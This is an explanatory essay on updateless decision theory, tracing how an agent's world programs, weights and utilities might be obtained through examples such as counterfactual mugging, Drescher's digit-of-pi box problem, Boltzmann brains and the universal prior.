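# Where an Updateless Agent's World Programs Come From

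## What updateless decision theory takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything that affects the result. On the usual account, the agent starts with a probability for each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best average outcome under the revised probabilities. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't revise its probabilities. It judges its options by their results across all the worlds it cares about, including worlds that its observations have ruled out.

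The computer engineer Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In the theory, a world program is a program, or more generally a mathematical object, that describes a whole possible world, including any places where the agent's own algorithm runs. The agent starts with a set of world programs and preferences about how they should run. Dai's post leaves open how anyone would obtain either, a question that Dai and several others have worked on since. The set might come from a description of the problem, from observations, from physics or from human values.

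### Dai's design

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. S receives a string of bits X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must decide by returning a string Y. The advice "run S" doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

Dai starts with consequences inside mathematics. If a program P calls S as a subroutine, the string S returns affects P's later steps. An S that knows something about P can work out how each string would affect it and return the one that makes P run the way S prefers. Programs that don't contain a copy of S can also depend on its choice. A program might contain another routine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of it, and S's choice then still constrains how that program runs. Dai calls these logical consequences. They explain how the theory handles predictors, because the output of a routine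 that correctly works out what S will do depends on S's output.

Dai extends this to the physical world by treating the universe as one more program that runs S somewhere inside it. Preferences about the universe then become preferences about how that program runs. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to needs preferences about every candidate.

The full design goes as follows. The programmer codes S with a vector ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ of the programs it cares about. Each program Pi has possible execution histories, an execution history Ei being the full record of what happens when Pi runs. A vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history for each program, therefore describes one complete way for everything to go, and a utility function U assigns a number to every such vector. When S receives X, it considers each string Y that it could return. For each one it forms a probability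 distribution P_Y over the vectors of histories, which expresses how likely the programs are to run in just those ways if S returns Y. It then returns the string Y* that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the vectors of histories.

Once Y is fixed, how a program runs is a matter of mathematics, and an agent that could reason without limit would know it. The formula uses probabilities because any real agent faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. For example, nobody knows whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is even, although the definition of π determines the answer. Dai had no theory of how to handle this uncertainty, so he put in a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that somehow lets the agent estimate how the world programs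 would run if it gave a certain output. He also calls the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, still describes logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formalisation.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), restated the design without its motivation, which makes it easy to see what someone must supply before the agent can do anything: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the histories that each program might produce, the utility function, and the mathematical intuition. The last is a function M(X, Y, E) that gives the probability of the vector E if the algorithm answers X with Y. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities sum to one over all vectors. M doesn't require the programs' source code, only enough information about them to give the probabilities.

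In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an output for each possible input, instead of a single output. LessWrong illustrates the reason with an agent that sees one face of a coin and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other face, would have picked differently. An agent that chooses each output separately can end up with $10, while one that chooses a policy always gets $20.

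### Weights and utilities

The utility function in Dai's design takes the whole vector of histories at once, so what the agent wants in P1 may depend on what happens in P2. Things are simpler if the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what goes on in the others. Dai notes that one can then represent them by a probability distribution over the programs together with a utility function for each program's execution:

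U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …

Here wi is the weight of program Pi, and ui(Ei) is how good the history Ei is. From here on, "the list" means the programs together with their weights.

Dai illustrated what independence excludes with an example in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) and the discussion below it. A coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and in each world the agent gets an apple or an orange. If the agent prefers an apple to an orange in the heads world when the tails world contains an apple, independence requires it to have the same preference when the tails world contains an orange. An agent that wants one fruit of each kind across the two worlds violates this requirement, because it ranks both mixed outcomes above two apples and above two oranges. Dai's general formula can represent that ranking, but the weighted sum cannot, whatever weights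 and separate utilities are chosen. Dai thought it clear that human preferences satisfy independence at least approximately, but said he didn't know why they should. Whether they ought to is still disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming irrational or open to exploitation.

Even when the weighted sum exists, it isn't unique, because only the product of weight and utility affects what the agent does. Suppose one agent gives two worlds a weight of 0.5 each and values a dollar at 1 in both. Another gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and values a dollar at 0.625 in the heavier world and 2.5 in the lighter one. The products are all 0.5, so the two agents will make the same choice in every situation involving money. Dai says more generally, in the same discussion, that a set of preferences can usually be split into probability and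 utility in many ways. A world therefore has a definite weight only after someone has fixed how utility in one world compares with utility in another.

Whatever the weights are, they stay put. The agent does not lower the weight of a world on finding evidence against it.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being known to be honest and to predict people's choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 when asked. Omega now tells you that the coin landed the first way and asks for the $100. The game won't repeat, and paying gains you nothing in the world you are in. Before the toss, though, being disposed to pay has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

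According to LessWrong, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common decision theories, refuse to pay once Omega has asked, although they would see the value of agreeing if the matter came up early enough.

Dai writes the problem as a short program P that takes the result of the coin as its argument. (He has Omega ask on heads, where Nesov has tails.) The program sets a variable for the agent's balance to 100. On heads, it calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it never calls S at all. It runs a prediction routine that estimates what S would return on the input "heads", and adds 10,000 if the estimate is "give $100". The agent's list holds P("heads") and P("tails") with a weight of one half each, and its utility is the final balance. With a perfect predictor the results are these:

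| Output of S on "heads" | Balance in P("heads") | Balance in P("tails") | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So the agent pays. The difference between the averages is 4,950, the same as Nesov's figure.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Let q be the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the routine predicts payment if S pays, and r the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. The two worlds each have weight one half. Paying costs 100 in one and gains an average of 10,000 × (q − r) in the other, so the agent should pay whenever q − r is greater than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time whichever way S chooses is good enough.

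The agent learns from the input "heads" which of the two worlds contains this call to S, yet P("tails") keeps its full weight in the sum. AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), took the whole theory to be that the agent maximises unconditional expected utility instead of conditioning on what it has observed. On this reading, the point at which Omega predicts the agent is equivalent, for the decision, to another point at which the agent itself acts.

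Evidence still guides an updateless agent, because it determines which programs the agent's answer can affect. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent sees the balls drawn so far and states a probability that the next is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The list contains a program for each order in which the balls could come out. Before the first draw the best answer is 5/10. After one red ball it is 4/9, the same as a Bayesian's, but the agent gets there without reweighting any programs. Programs in which a white ball came out first never call S with the history "red", so the answer to that input doesn't affect their scores. Of the programs that do make that call, 4/9 have a red second ball. In counterfactual mugging the tails program contains a predictor, so the answer to "heads" affects that program too, and this is why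 the updateless agent's answer differs from an ordinary Bayesian's.

### The missing translation

The example works smoothly because Dai wrote the world program himself. It has a variable for the agent's balance, a line that calls S, and a coin with two named results. A program for the physical universe would presumably have none of these, so someone who cares about money or people would have to specify what in the program they care about. If the programmers faithfully translate their preferences about the universe into preferences about a program, the agent's choices should serve the original preferences, but Dai calls this translation "a second major open problem", next to logical uncertainty. Later in the post, where he suggests caring about all mathematical structures by default, he restates it as the problem of mapping fuzzy human preferences to well-defined preferences over mathematical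 objects.

A commenter under the post compared the task to using engineering software. An engineer knows the laws of mechanics and her building plan explicitly, so she can type them in and let the computer do the rest. People act on their preferences all the time but can't state them fully enough to type them in.

Dai's agent needs a list of world programs, a weight for each, and a standard for what counts as good inside each. The mugging example supplies all three, and changing any one of them can reverse the agent's decision.

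Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on which worlds were on its list to begin with, and at what weights. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter invented a counterpart to Omega called No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a No-mega world is on the list with weight p, and the two Omega worlds share the remaining 1 − p equally. Being willing to pay then gains 4,950 × (1 − p) and loses 10,000 × p, so the agent should refuse if p is above roughly 0.33. Meeting Omega gives the agent no reason to remove the No-mega world from the list.

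The weights matter in the original problem as well. If the asking world has weight w and the paying world 1 − w, the agent does better by paying only while w is below 100/101 (about 0.99). Nesov adds a postscript in which the coin is deterministic and comes out on the asking side in nearly all worlds. An agent that weights worlds by how common they are would then refuse, while one that keeps equal weights because it couldn't have foreseen the toss would pay.

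Dai sets utility equal to the agent's balance. If the agent instead cared only about having at least $50, it would refuse to pay, because refusing secures that amount in both worlds and paying secures it in only one.

### Terms for the three questions

The best-known general proposal for the weights relies on description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a very short description because a one-line loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior weights all computable possibilities so that each extra bit of description length halves the weight. A world whose shortest program has 200 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 210.

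UDT can use any prior, as a participant in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) pointed out, and Dai's own toy problems use small, specialised ones. Another participant observed that the equal weights in counterfactual mugging don't come directly from the universal prior. No algorithm can compute description lengths in general, so people assign one half to each world because they see no reason why the heads world should have a shorter program than the tails world. The weights therefore rest on logical uncertainty about the prior, which raises Dai's other open problem again.

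Deciding whether a program belongs on the list often involves finding the agent in it. Dai's P calls S by name, but a program that computes the motion of particles has no line that does so. Finding the agent there requires a bridge, a rule linking a description of the physical world to the agent's inputs and outputs. For a thermostat, the input might be the height of a certain column of mercury, and the output the closing of a certain switch. With a different bridge, the same particles might contain no thermostat, or several.

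The remaining terms concern what counts as good inside a program. An ontology is the set of kinds of objects and states that a model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology includes pieces and squares but not wood or ivory. Every goal is defined in some ontology, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal has no clear meaning. For example, a machine from the 1780s might have the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a house, where caloric is the fluid that many chemists of the time believed heat to be. The machine then studies physics and concludes that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist. It could now try to maximise the total energy of the molecules or the temperature of the rooms, or it could decide that no outcome is better than any other, and its original goal doesn't determine which.

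Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an arbitrary model of the world, the things that a goal refers to. An agent can face this problem even if its model has never changed. For example, it might have a perfect model of a town, a table of every particle's position and velocity, and be asked to keep the town's dogs safe. The dogs are in the table, but no entry is labeled "dog". An updateless agent would have to solve this problem for every program on its list, and the programs may represent dogs in entirely different ways.

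Even when every object in the world is easy to find, the design can't accommodate indexical values, which are preferences that refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about "me" or "here". Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in separate rooms, and there is cake for only one. Dai's utility function takes complete histories as its argument, so it can rank cake in the left room above cake in the right room, but both copies then share that ranking permanently. It can't make each copy want the cake for itself. Attaching weights to positions within a world would not easily fix this. Shortly before he proposed UDT, Dai argued in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that what happens at one location can affect another, or affect how much the agent values it, and that in such cases one can't evaluate a choice location by location and average the results.

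In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai acknowledges that people do seem to have indexical values and says that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming those values away. The post also discusses anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or finds oneself in a particular position. UDT turns rival approaches to anthropic reasoning into different preferences over worlds, and Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where those preferences are supposed to come from.

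## Drescher's objection that one problem can be written as two programs

The simplest way to get a world program is to translate a problem's description into one, as Dai did for counterfactual mugging. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that the translation can decide the answer before the agent does any reasoning, because one description can fit two programs that call for opposite choices. He raised the objection in the comments on his own 2010 LessWrong post, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, which began as a criticism of a different theory.

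### A bet on a digit of pi

In timeless decision theory, developed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent treats its choice as fixing the output of a certain computation and of every other computation that depends on it. When Drescher asked what "depends" means here, Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher then found a case in which this definition leads the agent to make the wrong choice.

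His case is a variant of the transparent-boxes problem. An agent faces two boxes and can see into both. The small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the large box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, an infallible predictor simulated what the agent would do if it saw a full large box. In the ordinary version, the predictor filled the large box if the simulated agent one-boxed and left it empty otherwise.

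Drescher adds a second computation. Let D be true if the simulated agent one-boxes, and let E be true if the i-th digit of pi is zero, where i is an enormous number that the predictor picked at random. The predictor now fills the large box if exactly one of D and E is true. The agent knows i but cannot compute the digit, so it assigns E a probability of 0.1. It also strongly wants E to be true.

If the agent sees the million, it can infer that exactly one of D and E is true. If it then supposes that it will two-box, D must be false, so E must be true and the digit must be zero. By Yudkowsky's definition the digit therefore depends on the choice, and the agent takes both boxes to make the digit zero, even though its choice has no effect on the digits of pi.

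To show that two-boxing is a mistake, Drescher imagines a large number of agents, each with its own value of i. About a tenth of both the one-boxers and the two-boxers have a zero digit, but about nine tenths of the one-boxers get the million and only a tenth of the two-boxers do. A commenter objected that every two-boxer who sees the million also has a zero digit, so an agent that sees it could choose to be one of them. Drescher replied that this doesn't follow if the large box would probably have been empty had the agent been going to two-box, even though the agent can see that it is full.

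Yudkowsky accepted that the definition needed repair. He leaned towards separating the mathematical facts that an agent works out from those it learns by looking at something physical, such as a box. Drescher doubted that this distinction would work. Someone who reads an automatic theorem prover's result on a screen is looking at a physical object, but has surely learned some mathematics. Drescher asked why one shouldn't treat the whole problem as mathematics and work out directly what each choice would entail. Dai answered that updateless decision theory already does roughly this, and showed how.

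### Dai's program

Dai's world program P takes i as its argument and runs as follows:

1. Compute the i-th digit of pi. Set E to 1 if it is zero and to 0 otherwise.
2. Run the prediction routine on S, the agent's algorithm, with the inputs i and "box contains $1M". Set D to 1 if the routine predicts one-boxing and to 0 otherwise.
3. If exactly one of D and E is 1, the large box is full. Call S with i and "box contains $1M", and store the answer as C, which is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. The payout is 1,001,000 − 1,000 × C.
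4. If not, the large box is empty. Call S with i and "box is empty", and store the answer as C. The payout is 1,000 − 1,000 × C.
5. In both cases, add a billion to the payout if E is 1.

The billion represents the agent's wish for E to be true. The answer to "box is empty" is easy, because the predictor never considers that input and the answer affects only whether the agent gets the $1,000. S should take both boxes there. Its answer to "box contains $1M" affects both the prediction and the payout. Without the billion, the results are these:

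| Answer to "box contains $1M" | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one-box | large box empty, 1,000 | large box full, 1,000,000 | 900,100 |
| two-box | large box full, 1,001,000 | large box empty, 1,000 | 101,000 |

Nothing S does affects E, so the billion adds 10^8 to both averages and doesn't change which is higher. S one-boxes despite seeing the money, because it compares policies over every way that P could run, including the runs in which the large box is empty.

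### Drescher's program

Drescher called this elegant and agreed with the answer, but he asked why Dai was entitled to write S both inside the predictor and where the agent acts. His rival program, P1, is the same except that the prediction routine runs on a fixed algorithm, S1, while the agent that chooses is still S. He paired it with a second program, P2, containing a fixed S2 for which the prediction comes out the other way, and left the billion out of both.

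In P1 nothing that S returns can change D. The average payouts, again assuming that S takes both boxes when the large one is empty, are:

| | S one-boxes on seeing the million | S two-boxes on seeing the million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor's fixed algorithm one-boxes | 900,100 | 901,000 |
| Predictor's fixed algorithm two-boxes | 100,900 | 101,000 |

Two-boxing is better in both rows, by 900 in the upper row and 100 in the lower. An agent with P1 and P2 on its list would therefore take both boxes. P permits only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because the predictor examines the same algorithm that makes the choice. Of those two cells, the one-boxing cell has a far larger payoff.

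The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a criticism of a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He holds that in the ordinary transparent-boxes problem the rational choice is to take both boxes, which guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He accepts that almost all one-boxers end up with a million dollars and that most two-boxers leave with $1,000. But he doesn't think the payoffs to each kind of agent determine which choice is rational, so Drescher's count of winners and losers wouldn't persuade him. The dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers thus reappears as a choice between S and S1 in the second step of a program.

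Drescher objected that a decision theory is supposed to work out what depends on the agent's decision, so it begs the question if the programmer must already know this to pick the right program. He thought P was right and P1 was wrong, but thought someone still had to explain why.

Drescher saw a similar difficulty in deciding which facts should be inputs to S and which part of the program. Dai treats seeing the million as an input. A programmer could instead take it as given and write a program in which the large box is always full. Exactly one of D and E would then be true in every run, so if the agent two-boxed, the digit would be zero and the agent would get an extra billion. The agent would therefore take both boxes, and Drescher's original problem would return.

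### Whether the problem is underspecified

One commenter replied that the world program is part of the problem, not part of its analysis. The commenter argued that a problem is equally tricky in English and in code, and that Dai had merely translated this one faithfully. Drescher answered that several programs may be faithful to the same description and still embody different analyses. The commenter's point holds when a problem is originally given as a program, but this one was given in English.

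The next reply was that if two translations of a problem into programs don't give the same output for every combination of inputs, the problem is underspecified. A decision theory that gave different answers for equivalent programs would be seriously defective, but a theory that looks only at which outputs go with which inputs will always give them the same answer.

The same thread contains a problem that is underspecified in this way. An agent must pick red or green, and is told that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Dai and another participant wrote different programs for this. In Dai's, one colour is correct from the start, and Omega reports the simulation's death only if the simulated agent picks wrong. An agent that always picks green then survives in the world where green is correct. In the other version, whichever colour the simulation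 picks becomes the wrong one, and the agent dies whatever its policy. The disagreement ended once each had said what procedure Omega was following.

P and P1 are harder to separate. Drescher pointed out that, with the billion removed from P, they have the same causal structure and give the same payout for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in what the payout would have been if S had returned something else. More detail about the boxes, the money or the order of events wouldn't settle which of those payouts is correct. He concluded that the solution is underspecified rather than the problem, because the theory should include a way to work out what would have happened. This seems right as a reply to the charge that the problem is underspecified, provided that S and S1 do give the same answer. If they don't, the two programs describe different situations.

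A further comment questioned that proviso. If S has to equal S1, which is already part of the world, the player never chooses anything, but if S can differ, Omega has simulated somebody else. The commenter suggested that Dai should have written P as a function of S, since S is what the player controls. That removes the ambiguity from the program, because the predictor and the agent then receive the same policy. But it doesn't explain how the programmer knew to send the policy to both, and a program for a whole physical universe may have no parameter for a policy.

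### When two computations count as the same

Dai's own reply began by correcting the reading of S in P as a variable. S is a constant, a particular piece of code that implements the theory. If S1 is the same code as S, then P1 is just P with one copy renamed and the billion removed. Deterministic code can't return two different answers to the same input, so the top-right and bottom-left cells of the second table describe impossible runs. An agent with a reasonable mathematical intuition would notice this and one-box in P1 too, since the logical consequences in *Towards a New Decision Theory* don't require the predictor to call S by name. If S1 is different code that would have given the same answer whatever S did, then P1 describes a different predictor, and two-boxing is correct.

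So a programmer's ability to type S1 in place of S isn't enough to make the objection succeed. The objection still has force for predictors that are neither exact copies of the agent nor plainly unrelated to it. Drescher lists the ways two computations can fall in between. They may run on different hardware or use different algorithms. They may agree on the input that matters here and disagree on others, or agree only after someone translates the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. A predictor that uses a rough model of the agent's habits might fit several of these descriptions, and then it isn't clear whether to write S inside the predictor.

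Yudkowsky's example of a harmless link between computations is a pair of pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus. Someone could know the full physical state of both and be confident that their displays will match, without knowing what either will display. In a commenter's numerical version, both calculators are working on 123 × 456, and a person who sees 56,088 on Mars knows what the one on Venus shows. The circuits can be entirely different, but the person must know that both received the same problem.

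Matching answers are not enough for control, though. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Omega tells the agent that another player, X, makes the same move as the agent. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, which the agent could not change by cooperating. Omega may have simulated the agent, seen it defect, and noticed that the answers match.

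Drescher later thought he should amend P1 so that both S and the prediction routine receive the information that S and S1 give the same answer. That information is true of a copy of the agent and could also be true of the piece of paper, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to treat S1's answer as fixed. Yudkowsky proposed that the agent controls X only if its reason for expecting a match doesn't rely on anyone having already run the agent's computation. Comparing two pieces of code and proving that they must agree meets this condition, but running both and comparing the results doesn't. By this test, P is the right program when the agent knows that the predictor runs the agent's own code. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc. Drescher asked exactly what the rule forbids an agent to infer, and warned that it would be circular if applying it required already knowing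 what depends on the decision.

In Dai's design, the mathematical intuition determines what depends on the decision. S is fixed code, so it really gives at most one of the answers the agent considers, and supposing that it gives any other means supposing something false about mathematics. It is natural to suppose that an exact copy's answer would change along with S's. But Dai leaves the mathematical intuition as a placeholder, with no rule for a predictor that computes the same answer in a different way, so this part of Drescher's objection remains unanswered.

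Dai also denied that a real agent would need anyone to choose between P and P1. It would care about all possible world programs and look for those that call it with its actual inputs, including whatever Omega had told it about the problem. Its list would include programs of both kinds, as different worlds with different weights. Suppose that P has weight w, and that a version of P1 whose fixed algorithm one-boxes has the remaining 1 − w. One-boxing gains 799,100 in P and loses 900 in P1, so the agent should one-box if w is above about 0.0011. At these stakes, a programmer's preference between the two programs hardly matters as long as P has some appreciable weight. But the figure of 799,100 assumes that the prediction changes with S's answer, and the agent would have to establish that for itself for every program on the list whose predictor isn't a plain copy of S.

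## Dai's proposal to care about all of mathematics

Dai told Drescher that a real agent would care about all possible world programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he had gone further and proposed a list that contains every kind of mathematical structure.

The idea builds on the work of the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who sorted the possible kinds of multiverse into four levels. Level I consists of regions of space too far away for us to observe, and Level III consists of the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. At Level IV, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Our universe is presumably one such structure, and a universe with entirely different laws is another.

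Dai suggests that a general decision theory should take Level IV as its default, for two reasons. Nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. People may also have preferences about the structures themselves, in which case it doesn't matter whether the structures also exist physically. For instance, someone might want the inhabitants of an imagined universe to live well without believing that the universe exists.

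Many mathematical structures don't run, so they have no execution histories for the agent to rank. Dai suggests defining the agent's preferences over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory, which is close to the later idea of stating preferences as logical theories. The agent would then try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and it can reason about. Dai acknowledges that this requires solving both of his open problems, logical uncertainty and the translation of preferences, in their most general form.

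### How observations narrow the list

An agent that cares about all of mathematics can still ignore most of it when making a particular decision. It can leave a program out of the calculation if the program never calls the agent with the agent's present input and doesn't depend on the agent's answer in any other way.

To see why this is safe, suppose that the agent's preferences about each program are independent. The total value of an answer Y is then C + R(Y), where C is the weighted utility of all the programs that the answer doesn't affect and R(Y) is that of the rest. C is the same for every answer, so it can't change which answer is best. A Bayesian would delete the programs that the evidence rules out and divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This division rescales R(Y) by the same factor for every Y, so it doesn't change the best answer either.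 The two methods agree whenever the programs that the answer affects are the same ones that the evidence doesn't rule out.

In Dai's urn, the five red and five white balls can come out in 252 different colour orders, all with the same weight. Half of the orders begin with red, and of those 126, 56 have a red ball next and 70 a white one. If the agent answers p after one red ball, its total score for the second ball across these orders is

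56 · log p + 70 · log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 56/126 = 4/9. Over a whole run, the best predictions score about −7.98 with logarithms to base 2, both in the sample run that Dai printed and in every other order, because together they give each order a probability of 1/252.

### Copies that form by chance

Some of the programs that do call the agent look like ones it should disregard. In a universe that is large or long-lived enough, randomly moving particles will occasionally form a working brain, which cosmologists call a Boltzmann brain. A few of these brains will have exactly the memories and sensations that make up the agent's input. If the random motion goes on forever, there will be infinitely many of these matching brains, and an updateless agent chooses for all of them at once.

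Most choices made by Boltzmann brains achieve nothing. A brain that decides to plant a tree has no soil to plant it in and falls apart within moments. Its world turns out much the same whatever the brain decides, so that world adds almost the same amount to the value of every answer.

This reasoning doesn't cover immediate pleasures. Suppose the agent can either enjoy a pleasant thought, worth 1 to every copy that has it, or make an effort that is worth 100 later to the copies that survive. Let the ordinary copies have total weight A and the chance copies total weight B. The thought is worth A + B and the effort 100 × A, so the effort is better only if B is less than 99 × A. If every copy counts equally and there are infinitely many chance copies, the agent should always take the pleasure.

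Weighting by description length can keep B small. It takes many bits to specify one particular fluctuation in a vast stretch of space and time, and each bit halves the weight. David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, used this argument in a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong until a reader pointed out that one could describe the ordinary brain and then add "the first thing like it in the later chaos", which takes only a fixed number of extra bits. But if that phrase takes 20 bits, the chance copy still has only about a millionth of the ordinary copy's weight, so the effort is clearly worthwhile.

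The last post in the series, Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), adds that nearly all Boltzmann brains experience chaos. An agent may care to some extent about a collection of moments made up almost entirely of Boltzmann brains, but if its own experience is orderly, its choices affect only a tiny fraction of that collection. As long as the collection has a limited total weight, almost all of the agent's influence lies elsewhere.

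### What the weights could mean

These arguments all depend on how much weight each world gets. Putting every world on the list doesn't determine the weights, and they can't all be equal. There are infinitely many worlds, so if each had the same positive weight, however small, the total would be infinite.

Dai asked what such weights could mean in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He listed four interpretations, with objections to each:

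| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight expresses | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one | Belief that it is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that selects the real one. |
| All of them | Belief that one is in it | Before observing anything, one has no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't be equal. |
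| All of them, to different degrees | How real it is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines them. |
| All of them | How much one cares about it | The amounts seem arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be. It also adds another hard problem to those about values. |

Dai thought arbitrariness was the main problem with all four. Weights that someone holds before observing anything should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The universal prior, for instance, depends on the length of programs on some universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Anyone who examined the weights could work out which machine it was, and Dai asks where that information came from. To the suggestion that evolution built useful information into our genes, Dai replies that we can trust this information only if evolution works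 roughly like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution needs a prior of its own.

Dai leaned towards interpreting the weights as degrees of caring, because that interpretation tolerates arbitrariness best. It also suits updateless decision theory, in which a weight affects a decision only after the agent multiplies it by a utility.

Matolcsi gives another reason to doubt that probabilities are independent of values. In the opening post of his series, *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he tries to define a probability as the odds at which a person would be equally willing to bet either way, and tests this definition on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. At each waking, she chooses between getting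 a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p. Her probability for heads is the p at which she has no preference.

If two forgotten pieces of chocolate are worth twice as much as one, the bet on heads is worth 1/2 and the alternative is worth p/2 + 2p/2, so they are equal when p is 1/3. If she instead thinks that having the same experience twice and forgetting it is worth no more than having it once, only the chance of at least one piece matters. The alternative is then worth p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2, and p is about 0.382. Her "probability" for a fair coin depends on how she values repeated experiences. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday matters such as rain. For questions about copies and simulations, he asks only which action has better consequences across all the worlds it affects.

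### Whether caring is too permissive

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why people shouldn't favour the worlds where everything goes well for them, if they may choose their weights. Dai answered that people don't have those weights, and that switching to them would be like changing one's utility function to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. Someone who would keep behaving as before already cares more about simple worlds.

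The commenter thought this was a good point but also appealed to the memory that wishing for things had never worked. Memory isn't enough for an updateless agent, because it would have the same memories in a world where wishes fail until today and come true from tomorrow as in an ordinary one. Only the weights it assigns to worlds can give it a reason to plan for the ordinary ones.

Even if people care more about simple worlds, the difference may be smaller than the universal prior implies. Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all mathematically possible worlds exist and are equally real. A program for a world where this happens would have to include the announcement. If this added 100 bits, the world's weight would fall by a factor of about 10^30.

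Benya thinks the announcement would probably be true but isn't certain. One plan is to act as if some worlds might be more real than others until something this strange happens, and only then as if all are equally real. The plan seems rather good to Benya, though it would be silly under the universal prior, where worlds with such an announcement have almost no weight and an agent gains next to nothing by being right in them. This suggests that Benya's concern for complicated worlds falls off much more slowly than the universal prior's weights do.

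A commenter on Benya's post objected that if all possible worlds exist, someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter can defend the belief by claiming to care most about the worlds that contain one. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who defends weighting worlds by simplicity as a matter of preference, accepted that there is no objective difference between his weighting and the teapot believer's. But he said that from his own point of view, simple worlds really do matter more, just as killing really is wrong. The commenter replied that experiments could then fail to settle disputes. If two groups measured simplicity differently and expected different results from a particle collider, the group that turned out to be wrong could say that it had only been caring about a different world.

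The reply is damaging if weights are supposed to explain why the world looks orderly. It does less damage to Dai's proposal, which uses weights to decide what to do. A group that keeps preparing for results that don't occur in some worlds will do badly in those worlds, and its members can defend the policy only if they care little about what happens there.

### The universal prior as a measure of value

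In a comment under Benya's post, Dai argued that the universal prior may seem reasonable because it can't differ too much from the right prior, whatever that is, as long as the right prior is computable. This was its original appeal, and it has little to do with liking simplicity. If a K-bit program computes a set of weights, none of them can be more than 2^K times the corresponding weight in the universal prior, up to a constant factor. Someone whose pattern of concern takes 20 bits to specify can therefore give a world at most about a million times the weight that the universal prior assigns it. There is no lower bound, so they can also care about that world far less, or not at all.

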